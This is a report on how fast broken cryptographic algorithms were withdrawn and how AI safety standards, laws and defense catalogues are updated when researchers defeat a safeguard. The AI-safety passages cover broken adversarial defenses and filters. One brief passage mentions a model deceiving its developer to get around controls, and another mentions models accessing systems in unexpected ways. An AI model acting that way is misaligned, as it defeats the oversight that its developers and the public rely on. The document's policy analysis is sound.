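Google cites "increased urgency" without naming the AI discoveries as the cause, but the timing makes a connection likely. Google's choice of replacement also suggests a connection. It would prefer the new certificates to come from authorities that follow an older NSA list, which requires larger conventional keys. Those keys would add little protection against a quantum computer, so Google may be worried about attacks that run on ordinary computers.

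OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had separately used unreleased models to find cryptographic weaknesses, according to a security newsletter, BagheeraAltered's *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (2026). Each company now expects to switch to post-quantum algorithms by the middle of 2027, years ahead of its earlier schedule. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, moved its target for the switch from 2029 to 2027.

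Cryptanalysis by AI has therefore changed some companies' schedules, but not NIST's dates of 2030 and 2035. Outsiders can't easily judge whether those dates should change. Wang, Yin and Yu published their attack on SHA-1, so anyone could check the loss of 11 bits. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods to avoid helping attackers, and haven't said which algorithms are affected, how much computation an attack would take or whether it would need a quantum computer.

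## How quickly did products and courses follow cryptography's withdrawals?

RC4, a once-common cipher, largely disappeared from web traffic within five years of the first serious attack on its use there, but Windows still accepted it by default for company logins until 2026. After other withdrawals, the most visible products also changed sooner than the rest. There is little evidence about how quickly courses changed.

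The table covers four algorithms. The last column matters most, because an official withdrawal doesn't show what people actually use.

| Algorithm | Early public warning | Practical break | Official withdrawal | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1993 | 2004 (collisions), 2008 (forged authority) | March 2011, for signatures | About 30% of trusted website certificates sampled in 2008 |
| RC4 | 2001, in Wi-Fi | 2013 to 2015, on the web | February 2015, in TLS | 60% of connections in August 2013, almost none in March 2018 |
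| Triple DES | 1981, two-key version | August 2016 | End of 2015 (two-key), end of 2023 (three-key) | 1.4% of connections in mid-2012, 0.3% in early 2018 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2005 | 2012 | September 2013 | In more than 50 validated modules; actual use unmeasured |

### MD5 and the forged authority

MD5 is a hash function from 1991 that produces 128-bit fingerprints. Cryptographers pointed out weaknesses in 1993, and in August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang presented the first collisions. Certification authorities could have switched to SHA-1, but several kept signing certificates with MD5.

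Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues collected more than 100,000 website certificates for *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008). About 30,000 came from authorities that Firefox trusted, and about 9,000 of those used MD5. One company, RapidSSL, had issued 97% of the 9,000.

The team then used RapidSSL to forge a certification authority's certificate, which lets its holder issue trusted certificates for any website. They prepared it and an ordinary certificate, which covers only one website, with the same MD5 fingerprint. They then had RapidSSL sign the ordinary certificate and copied the signature onto the forged one.

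To calculate the collision on a cluster of game consoles, the team needed to know three days ahead what time and serial number RapidSSL would put in the certificate. Both were predictable because RapidSSL issued every certificate exactly six seconds after purchase and numbered them in order. It normally issued 800 to 1,000 over a long weekend, so the team chose a number about 1,000 ahead, then bought certificates on Sunday night until the counter was just below that number.

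The team dated the forged certificate authority August 2004 so that browsers would treat it as expired if anyone stole it. With a current date, all common browsers would have accepted it, and its holder could have impersonated any bank. VeriSign, RapidSSL's owner, stopped signing new RapidSSL certificates with MD5 on the day of the announcement, 30 December 2008, more than four years after researchers first published MD5 collisions. The IETF declared MD5 unacceptable for signatures in March 2011.

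MD5 lasted longer in places that fewer people checked. In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, spyware that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers had found a Microsoft licensing service that still signed certificates with MD5, and they used a collision to forge a Microsoft signature, which let them pass Flame off as a Windows update. Microsoft revoked the certificates within days of the discovery.

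### RC4, from recommended to prohibited

RC4 encrypts a message by combining it with a stream of random-looking bytes. Some byte values appear slightly too often at certain positions in the stream, so an attacker who sees the same password encrypted enough times can work it out statistically.

After an attack called BEAST threatened the main alternative to RC4 in September 2011, specialists advised website operators to prefer RC4 on older versions of TLS. A serious attack on RC4 in TLS followed in March 2013, and the IETF prohibited RC4 in TLS in February 2015. A lesson written in 2012 could have matched expert advice at the time and been dangerous by 2015.

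*Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) tracked RC4's decline in records of 319.3 billion connections, mostly from North American universities and research networks. RC4's share started falling almost 18 months before large numbers of browsers stopped offering it, so website operators began moving away from it first.

By 2018, almost no connections used RC4, but 39.9% of the distinct client configurations in the data still offered it. About 1.3 million servers, 3.4% of those scanned, chose RC4 when offered an older version of Chrome's list of ciphers. A large Iranian bank's website, for example, chose it over much stronger options.

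Mail servers were slower than websites to drop RC4. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) found that 82.3% to 86.5% of mail hosts still supported RC4 months after the IETF banned it, although fewer than 0.9% supported only RC4. *TLS in the wild* (2015) reports that up to 17% of connections in some mail and chat protocols used RC4, compared with about 10% on the web. The paper suggests that the push by academics, companies and open-source developers to improve web security had not reached those protocols.

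Some security products were slow too. *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (2018) examined devices that companies use to inspect their staff's encrypted traffic. Cisco, Sophos and Untangle had removed RC4 since tests in 2016, but WebTitan still offered it in 2017.

Switching an algorithm off can also cut off users. Cloudflare's *The Web is World-Wide, or who still needs RC4?* (2014) reports that only about 0.000002% of requests used RC4, but this still meant thousands of people. Cloudflare moved RC4 down its list of preferred ciphers instead of removing it.

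The longest delay was in Kerberos, the protocol that Windows networks use to check who is logging in. Slashdot's *Microsoft Will Finally Kill Obsolete Cipher That Has Wreaked Decades of Havoc* quotes an Ars Technica report that Windows had supported the RC4 cipher by default for 26 years, and that Microsoft acted after more than a decade of damaging hacks and criticism from a US senator. An attacker can obtain a login ticket encrypted with RC4 and then guess the account's password offline, according to Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026).

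Microsoft changed the default in stages. Its January 2026 update logged the logins that would fail, and the April update blocked them but let administrators undo the change. The July update removed that option, according to Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026). But administrators can still explicitly permit RC4 for particular accounts, and Microsoft had no plans in January to remove it from Windows, according to *What is going on with RC4 in Kerberos?* (WillAftring, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee. One reader replied that replacing thousands of RC4 keys on Linux machines would take until autumn or even winter.

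### Triple DES and two conflicting standards

Triple DES applies an older cipher, DES, three times because DES's 56-bit key is too short. One version uses two different keys and the other uses three. In 1981, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman described an attack on the two-key version, though it needed an unrealistic amount of data.

NIST withdrew support for two-key Triple DES in late 2015, but ISO/IEC kept both the two-key and three-key versions in its standard. *On the security of 2-key triple DES* (2016) describes considerable industry pressure to retain them. A company could therefore comply with an international standard while using a cipher that NIST had withdrawn. Similarly, some companies kept password expiry because one of several rulebooks still required it.

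Sweet32, published in August 2016, works against both versions because they encrypt data in blocks of only 64 bits. Counting pairs, as with SHA-1 collisions, shows that two encrypted blocks are fairly likely to match after about 2³² of them. In a common mode of encryption, a match reveals information about the two pieces of message behind it. At 8 bytes per block, the attacker needs roughly

2³² × 8 bytes ≈ 34 gigabytes

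encrypted under one key, which a long-running connection can supply.

By then few connections used Triple DES, which is also about ten times slower than its successor, AES. Yet Kotzias and colleagues found that clients still offered it in more than 69% of connections in 2018, probably as a last resort for outdated servers. NIST disallowed new encryption with the three-key version after 2023, at least five years after it had almost disappeared from web traffic.

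### A trapdoor in a NIST standard

With RC4 and MD5, companies were slow to follow good advice. With Dual_EC_DRBG, the official advice was bad.

Dual_EC_DRBG generates the random-looking numbers from which computers make secret keys, so anyone who can predict its output can break most of the encryption that depends on it. The NSA contributed it to an industry standard, and NIST included it in its own publication, SP 800-90, in 2006.

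The algorithm uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. There is a rule for adding points on the curve, and multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. The generator holds a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. Calculate the point sQ and output most of its x-coordinate.
2. Calculate the point sP and use its x-coordinate as the next secret number.

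If P and Q are random, an outsider can't get from the output to the next secret number. But suppose the person who supplied the points had picked a number d and set P = dQ. Then

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

That person can reconstruct sQ from an output and multiply it by d to get the next secret number. The output leaves out only 16 bits of the x-coordinate, so there are 65,536 possibilities to try. After that, they can predict every later output until the generator takes in fresh randomness.

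The NSA supplied the recommended P and Q. NIST learned of the possible trapdoor in 2005, while it was working on the industry standard. In 2006, researchers also showed that the output was biased, so some values appeared more often than they should. NIST could have fixed the bias by discarding more bits. That would also have made the trapdoor impractical, because discarding half of a 256-bit coordinate would leave 2¹²⁸ possibilities for an attacker to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

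In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the trapdoor at a cryptography conference, and the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time".

NIST reversed its position on Dual_EC_DRBG six years later, in September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days of the reports, NIST "strongly" recommended that people stop using the algorithm, in guidance quoted by *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020). *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) dates the algorithm's removal from the standard to 2014.

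### What the review found and what NIST changed

NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate. The committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes individual reports from a panel of experts. In one, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but found that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist at the time and deferred to the NSA, which also has the job of intercepting and decoding communications.

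NIST staff told the panel that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Answering the second question doesn't require guessing the NSA's intentions.

Product testing made the mistake worse. The standard let companies generate their own P and Q, but NIST validated only modules that included the original points. More than 50 validated modules contained the algorithm, and some versions of a commercial software library from RSA used it by default. A laboratory checking these products against the standard would have had no reason to reject them.

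From 2012 to 2015, other attackers exploited the design to decrypt traffic passing through Juniper's NetScreen devices, which companies use for private connections, according to *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017). Juniper had used its own parameters instead of the NSA's, as *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) notes, but the intruders replaced Juniper's Q with their own. Felten had warned in 2014 that a vendor or a malicious employee could create a trapdoor by substituting the points.

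The committee advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly, hold competitions where appropriate, and be prepared to reject the NSA's advice. In slides from the same year, NIST (2014) admitted there were "many reasons we should have rejected or modified" the algorithm. The NSA's research director later said it was "regrettable" that the agency had not dropped its support.

The law still required NIST to consult the NSA, but NIST began requiring standards to acknowledge the NSA's contributions, and Felten understood that NIST had taken on an elliptic-curve expert. It also put its procedures in writing, with a first draft in February 2014 (NIST, 2014) and a final version in 2016. These changes make it harder for the NSA to influence a standard unnoticed, but they don't prove that NIST would overrule the agency in a serious dispute.

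### SIKE, broken before it became a standard

NIST held an open competition to choose its post-quantum algorithms. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, entered in 2017, and on 5 July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, cryptographers at KU Leuven, published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure, and NIST never standardised it.

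Few companies had anything to replace. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real connections in 2019 but combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve method that the attack did not affect.

Open review still took almost five years to find the flaw in SIKE, even though the attack used a theorem from 1997. If NIST had chosen SIKE as a standard a month before the attack, it would have had to make an emergency withdrawal. The competition worked better than the handling of Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST treated unresolved doubts as a reason to wait, and because outsiders with no stake in a candidate had a clear reason to attack it.

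### Outdated cryptography in courses and code

University courses still cover withdrawn algorithms, though an outline doesn't necessarily show what students learn about them. Grassi's *Introduction to cryptology* lists RC4 and DES among the topics of a 2025/26 course at Eindhoven University of Technology. The *Course syllabus* from Chalmers, a Swedish university, gives MD5 and SHA-1 as its examples of hash functions. These algorithms may be good for explaining how ciphers and hash functions work, and neither listing recommends using them.

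Some teachers include cryptography's failures in their lessons. Slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university, describe "legacy crypto" as outdated, weakened or flawed. In the University of Siena's *LAB Cryptographic Failures*, students crack DES and exploit an MD5 collision. They see these algorithms fail, unlike students who test defensive distillation only against an attack it happens to resist.

Four courses are too few to show how common either approach is. There seems to be no survey of how many courses or textbooks present withdrawn algorithms as safe, so we can't use cryptography's record to judge how quickly teaching usually catches up.

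Researchers know more about code. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Felix Fischer and colleagues examined 1.3 million Android apps and found that 15.4% contained security-related code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of those apps, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet. Because "insecure" also covers faults other than outdated algorithms, such as failing to check a website's certificate, the study is better evidence that programmers copy bad advice than that the advice is old.

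*Operationalising Post Quantum TLS* (2026) has more direct evidence on outdated algorithms. Of 3,603 server configurations that listed their permitted ciphers, 37.6% included a weak option such as RC4, DES, Triple DES or MD5. The paper attributes this to copying from outdated sources without a security check. Some lists contained both strong and weak ciphers, which suggests that people added new ciphers without deleting old ones, as editors have done with lists of AI defenses.

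These configurations permit a weak cipher, but a modern browser would normally use a strong one. *A worldwide overview on the information security posture of online public services* (2023) found that more than 77% of the sites it examined accepted at least one weak cipher, and almost 5% accepted one it classed as insecure. A modern browser would normally use a strong cipher with these sites too.

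*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) found that code written by language models repeats familiar human errors, including keys written into the program and unsuitable cipher modes. Human programmers set a low standard for comparison, since an earlier study cited in the paper found that 10,327 of 11,748 Android apps (88%) misused at least one cryptographic function.

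Programmers also build outdated algorithms into the tools that AI assistants use. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes a server that gives assistants cryptographic functions, including one that encrypts with DES in ECB mode, which reveals patterns in the data. Another server built its login tokens with MD5. The same problem appears in ordinary software. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) cites Beego, a web framework that used MD5 to label stored data. It received a vulnerability number in 2024, twenty years after the first MD5 collisions. These individual cases don't show how often such mistakes occur.

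### What went with faster withdrawal

Public demonstrations sometimes brought quick action, as when VeriSign dropped MD5 within a day. The response was even larger to Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that could leak a server's private keys. At least 23.7% of servers were vulnerable when the bug became public in April 2014, but fewer than 2% were still vulnerable a month later, according to studies cited by Kotzias and colleagues. However, operators could fix Heartbleed with a software update, without giving up an algorithm that some of their visitors needed.

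A demonstrated attack wasn't always necessary or sufficient for products to drop an algorithm. Chrome rejected SHA-1 certificates shortly before anyone published a collision, but all the major browsers still supported Triple DES more than a year after the Sweet32 attack on it.

Having a replacement ready probably helped too. RC4 declined as more servers and browsers adopted TLS 1.2, which had better ciphers. Kotzias and colleagues saw no clear shift in traffic after earlier attacks on RC4's main alternative, and suggest that software patches or the lack of a better option may explain this. When NIST advised against Dual_EC_DRBG, users could switch to any of three other generators in the same standard.

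Withdrawal was also faster where someone could block the old algorithm. Browser makers could block it for websites, but nobody could do so for mail servers. Yet withdrawal took 26 years in Windows, even though Microsoft controlled the default the whole time.

These cases are too few to establish which of these conditions caused faster withdrawal. All four algorithms are famous failures, and the conditions often occurred together. In 2008, for example, MD5 had a dramatic demonstration, an available replacement and a single company that issued nearly all the affected certificates. Traffic measurements can show that use fell after an attack, but not what would have happened without the attack.

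Defensive distillation met two of the three conditions. It was publicly broken, and a better replacement followed within a year. But nobody could block its use the way browser makers blocked SHA-1.

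## How are safety standards for frontier models updated now?

Laws and standards that apply to frontier models are mostly updated through scheduled reviews every year or two, and few require anyone to act when researchers defeat a safeguard. They rarely name a defense. They usually set a goal, such as resisting attacks, and let companies decide how to meet it. This keeps defeated defenses out of the binding text, but they may still appear in the catalogues companies use to comply.

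A rule that names a technique, such as "use adversarial training", goes out of date when someone breaks the technique. A rule that requires a tested result can last longer. For example, it could require that an attacker who knows the defense succeeds in fewer than 5% of 1,000 attempts. Defensive distillation would have failed that test in 2016 with no change to the rule, as long as the tester kept up with new attacks. A goal with no test, such as "resist attacks", never goes out of date, but no system can clearly fail it until someone defines what counts as resisting.

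### The AI Act and its unfinished standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and able to withstand outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, companies must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article covers a frontier model only when it is part of a high-risk system. The amending law of July 2026 postponed these obligations.

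A technical standard will supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC have drafted it as prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, lists the public comment period as 15 May to 15 July 2026 (DIN, 2026).

The draft's contents list suggests an emphasis on testing. The clause on adversarial testing has headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing the test and deciding what the attacker knows. Other headings cover acceptance criteria and when to test during a system's life. Examples of measures are in an annex that is only informative. If the final version keeps this layout, including a defeated defense among the examples would do limited harm, because the system would still have to pass the tests. But a heading on attacker knowledge doesn't guarantee an adaptive test, and a static test can make a weak filter look perfect, as it did with PIGuard.

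The draft's introduction lets a company replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This helps a company that can't apply a technique, but it may not help one that wants to skip a technique because it doesn't work. The introduction also calls for protection "in line with the state of the art", which arguably already rules out a defense that Carlini and Wagner broke ten years ago.

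Correcting the draft before publication may be difficult. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. The committee would then address the comments in the next version, which it promised to start right after publication. The two bodies called this an exceptional and temporary measure to meet urgent demand.

If prEN 18282 takes this route, an expert could have pointed out in June 2026 that a defense had been defeated and still see it in the published standard. The Commission might catch the problem in its review. If it didn't, and accepted the standard, companies would get a presumption of conformity for following a text that the standard's own committee knew needed correcting.

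### The EU code of practice

The Act has separate obligations for the most capable general-purpose models, including adversarial testing. The Commission released a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

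The chapter calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and gives input and output filters as examples. Attackers have beaten most of the published filters that researchers have tested, so a developer who adds such filters won't necessarily meet the goal.

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, will review the code at least every two years, according to the law firm BCLP. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. If researchers defeat a safeguard just after a review, the code might not reflect that for two years. A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu called on the Commission to set out, when it published the code, a procedure for regular updates and, in rare cases, emergency changes.

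Companies that sign the code work to a shorter cycle, reassessing their own safety frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe a framework is no longer adequate. A successful attack on an important safeguard could well qualify. But the company itself makes the initial judgment, and it may be reluctant to conclude that its own safeguards have failed.

### ETSI's standard and its reading list

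ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, applies to AI systems generally, including generative ones. It requires developers and operators to design their systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", test them before release and give them only the permissions they need. The standard doesn't prescribe a robustness technique or set a pass mark.

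The rules on repeating tests are weaker. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and companies "should" use independent testers. Retesting therefore depends mainly on changes to the system. A new attack can defeat a system that hasn't changed, although the recommended regular threat reviews might alert the company to it.

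ETSI also gives a reading list for most of its principles. The list for the principle on withstanding attacks includes MITRE's ATLAS mitigations and the OWASP AI Exchange. ETSI lists the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues only under the next principle, on evaluating threats. A company looking for a defense would find a catalogue that recommends distillation before the report that describes how such defenses failed. Companies don't have to follow the reading lists to comply.

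Under ETSI's rules, a dated reference stays with the edition it names, while an undated one follows the latest version, including any corrections and new mistakes. The references to ATLAS and OWASP are undated, so when MITRE added defensive distillation to ATLAS by name in July 2026, the new text became part of ETSI's reading list without any decision by ETSI. The reference to NIST's report is to the 2023 edition, although NIST had published a new one nine months before the standard came out. ETSI also lists OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, which OpenAI had replaced in April 2025.

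One requirement is that companies include AI security content in their security training and review and update it regularly, for instance when "new substantial AI-related security threats emerge". An attack that defeats a known defense arguably counts as such a threat. But the attack on distillation is not new, so a trainer could check for new threats every year without ever revisiting the old lesson.

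ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. European standards bodies can therefore set a firm withdrawal date, but this one applies to whole documents, not to techniques within them.

Cadzow (2025) reports in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* that the standard grew out of a UK-led consultation. Cadzow, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible, also reports that the Commission had not invited ETSI to write standards for the AI Act. ETSI still mapped its requirements to the Act and found that they covered most of it, but the mapping does not give companies a presumption of conformity.

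### California's law and the companies' own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company applies safeguards, uses outsiders to assess whether they work, and takes account of national and international standards. The law contains no specific requirement on robustness, and the company chooses the safeguards and the tests.

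The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also describe "any criteria that trigger updates". A company could promise to revise its framework whenever someone defeats a safeguard, but the law doesn't require that trigger.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep the framework accurate, but also to keep it vague. A company that named a particular filter would have to change the framework before it could stop using that filter, which it could avoid by promising only "appropriate safeguards". Companies may also redact details to protect their cybersecurity. This can be sensible, but it makes it harder for outside researchers to tell whether they have already broken a listed safeguard.

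Another clause might discourage companies from relying on defeated safeguards. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company could reasonably praise a new filter that nobody had beaten. Once a successful attack became well known, the same claim would be harder to defend, even without a change in the law. This is only one possible reading of the clause, and the state's Attorney General alone can sue for the penalty.

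Incident reports are unlikely to reveal many failed defenses, because most reportable incidents involve actual harm. Companies must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They don't have to report a research paper that shows a filter failing.

The state's own review is narrower still. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. It doesn't have to consider whether safeguards still work, and its recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

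Under the law, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own, but must stop accepting them if they no longer meet the law's conditions. This is the law's one duty to withdraw something, and it does not cover safeguards that stop working.

Some companies had rules for updating their frameworks before California required any. Under the October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes. The board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. For the company's more dangerous models, that edition also set a requirement that didn't depend on any one filter. Red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model.

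An update can also loosen a framework. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to announce any change publicly.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

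By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This seems aimed more at a model's own misbehaviour than at hostile inputs, but such a control could also stop an assistant that was following an instruction planted in an email.

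The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work with little to audit against. Stan notes that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The audits will be much more useful if the auditors attack the controls instead of only confirming that they exist. Stan lists no deadline for revising the standards once they are in place.

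### How long would a correction take?

The table shows who could change each text if researchers defeated a widely used safeguard, what would normally prompt a change, and how long comparable work has taken.

| Text | Who can change it | What prompts a change | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | European Parliament and Council | A proposal from the Commission | About 8 months for the 2026 amendment |
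| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Comments on the draft, then work on a new version | About a year from enquiry to legal effect for EN 18286, the quality management standard |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | A review at least every two years | About 9 months to write the first version |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | A decision to revise it | 8 months from technical specification to European standard |
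| SB 53 | California's legislature | A new bill | About a year from introduction to taking effect |
| A framework under SB 53 | The company | A yearly review or the company's own criteria | No minimum; a material change must be published within 30 days |
| White House Accord | The companies and the administration | An agreement between them | About 9 weeks from signing to the first deadlines |

Companies can change their own frameworks fastest, while most of the public texts take eight months to a year to change, even after someone has decided to change them. A company that learns of an attack can fix its framework long before the law changes, but it can weaken the framework just as quickly.

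Technical corrections may take longer than some of these times suggest. The EU's amending law took effect six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems, and that deadline gave everyone involved a strong reason to hurry. An error about one defense is unlikely to create that kind of pressure. If prEN 18282 moves at the same pace as EN 18286, it will have legal effect around May 2027, and any correction held over for the next version will come later.

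A year would still be quick compared with the almost nine years NIST took to ban new signatures that used SHA-1. Delay also matters less when the text contains only a goal, because a company can replace a broken filter the same day without waiting for a change to Article 15 or EN 304 223.

### Do catalogues mark a defeated defense?

Catalogue editors can act much faster than legislators. MITRE publishes ATLAS in numbered releases, with creation and modification dates for individual entries, so a course author can compare two releases and see what changed. The last-modified date at the top of the file is less reliable. In release 2026.07 it is 27 May 2026, although MITRE rewrote the model-hardening entry on 31 July.

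MITRE also grades attack techniques by the evidence for them. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked against a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. Collecting publicly available models and data to prepare an attack, for example, is graded "realized". But the model-hardening entry has no comparable grade for defensive distillation.

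The OWASP AI Exchange has no release schedule. More than 170 selected authors edit it through GitHub, a site for shared projects, and others can suggest changes. Its *AI Security Overview* promises "continuous updates instead of occasional publications" and describes outdated guidance as one of the field's problems. Yet in November 2026 the Exchange still contained the weak entries on gradient masking and distillation.

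The editors had planned a major update before the summer of 2026, which included aligning the catalogue with NIST, ATLAS and ETSI. These sources differ on the defenses already shown to fail, so aligning with all of them could leave the catalogue still recommending those defenses.

The Exchange also influences formal standards. OWASP says it contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282 and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. The Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, is a co-editor in the European standards work for the AI Act. The draft's bibliography begins on page 55, so the committee must have cut or condensed OWASP's material. The editors may have removed the weak entries, or shortened them and lost the caveats.

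Anyone may copy the Exchange without naming it as the source. This helps good advice spread, but if OWASP corrects an entry, the editor of a standard or course that copied it may not know the text came from the Exchange. OWASP works with the SANS Institute on education, so its corrections could reach some instructors directly.

Between editions, NIST announces corrections in notes on its website. The page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has two. In April 2025, NIST announced a corrected file with updated author affiliations and better figure descriptions. In June, it reported an error in the opening pages and listed possible changes for a future edition. NIST could use such a note to announce that researchers had broken a defense described as resilient in the report, without waiting for the next edition. The last two editions came out 14 months apart.

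NIST's other work on AI security is partly secret. An executive order gave NIST and other agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). Secrecy may stop developers from training their models to pass the tests, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests are up to date. In August 2025, NIST separately proposed overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

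None of the three catalogues and reports has given gradient masking or defensive distillation a formal status such as "deprecated" or "disallowed". NIST's report comes closest, because it plainly describes how masking failed. A company's compliance software could look up the date when SHA-1 stops being permitted, but someone at the company has to interpret OWASP's vague warning about distillation.

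## Which update mechanisms would keep those standards current?

The two most helpful changes would probably be a public notice on a catalogue entry when researchers defeat the defense it lists, and a deadline for the editors to respond. An expiry date on each entry would cover defeats that nobody reports. No catalogue of AI defenses seems to have combined all three, so most of the evidence comes from cryptography and from medicine, where some guideline writers now revise their advice within weeks.

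### How far the comparison with ciphers holds

NIST can withdraw a cipher when its strength falls below 112 bits, but AI defenses rarely have a comparable number. Image defenses come closest because, as Carlini explained in 2024, they start with a specific claim, such as that the model stays accurate if an attacker changes every pixel by no more than a set amount. Others can then test the claim. Robust ML's *Adversarial Example Defenses*, a volunteer catalogue, pairs defenses with the attacks that break them, and Robust ML also offers software for stating a defense's threat model precisely. Prompt filters have no agreed unit like the pixel limit. Vassilev and colleagues reported for NIST in 2025 that benchmarks are so unreliable that results from different papers are "routinely incomparable".

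Ciphers also have a far larger safety margin. An attacker with 1,000 graphics cards, each trying ten billion keys a second, could try about 2⁶⁰ keys in a day. At that rate, breaking a cipher with 112 bits of strength would take about 16 trillion years. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should claim this kind of security for an AI defense that a cluster of graphics cards can beat in 24 hours.

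A broken AI defense is harder to identify than a broken hash function. Cryptographers could report that an attack had reduced SHA-1's strength by 11 bits. For language models, NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of misbehaving in some way, some prompt will make it do so. If the existence of an attack counted as a break, almost every defense would fail. A catalogue therefore has to compare attack success rates with and without the defense under a stated threat model, as researchers have done for image classifiers and prompt filters.

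People trust the AES cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break the full version, though nobody has proved it secure. In a talk, Carlini (2022) said AES was "basically perfect" after less than six years of work, whereas after more than six years of work on AI defenses, researchers were still publishing ones that undergraduates could break. By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses. Catalogue editors should therefore doubt a new AI defense more than a new cipher and recheck it sooner.

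Replacing an AI defense is also harder than replacing a cryptographic algorithm. A company can replace SHA-1 and still sign the same contracts, but replacing a robustness defense may make its model less accurate on ordinary inputs. NIST notes that a defense with better robustness and worse accuracy is not simply an improvement on the old one. A catalogue that suggests a substitute should therefore list its drawbacks as well as the protection it offers.

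Outside software can't block a defeated AI defense the way browsers blocked SHA-1. A website's certificate shows which algorithm signed it, but users can't see whether a company used defensive distillation to train its model. Software libraries could partly fill this gap by warning engineers who run a defeated defense. Eykholt and colleagues counted 31 defenses against adversarial examples in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for testing AI security, and its maintainers could add such warnings to the defeated ones. This is an inference from how software libraries work, and the warnings would not reach engineers who write the defense themselves.

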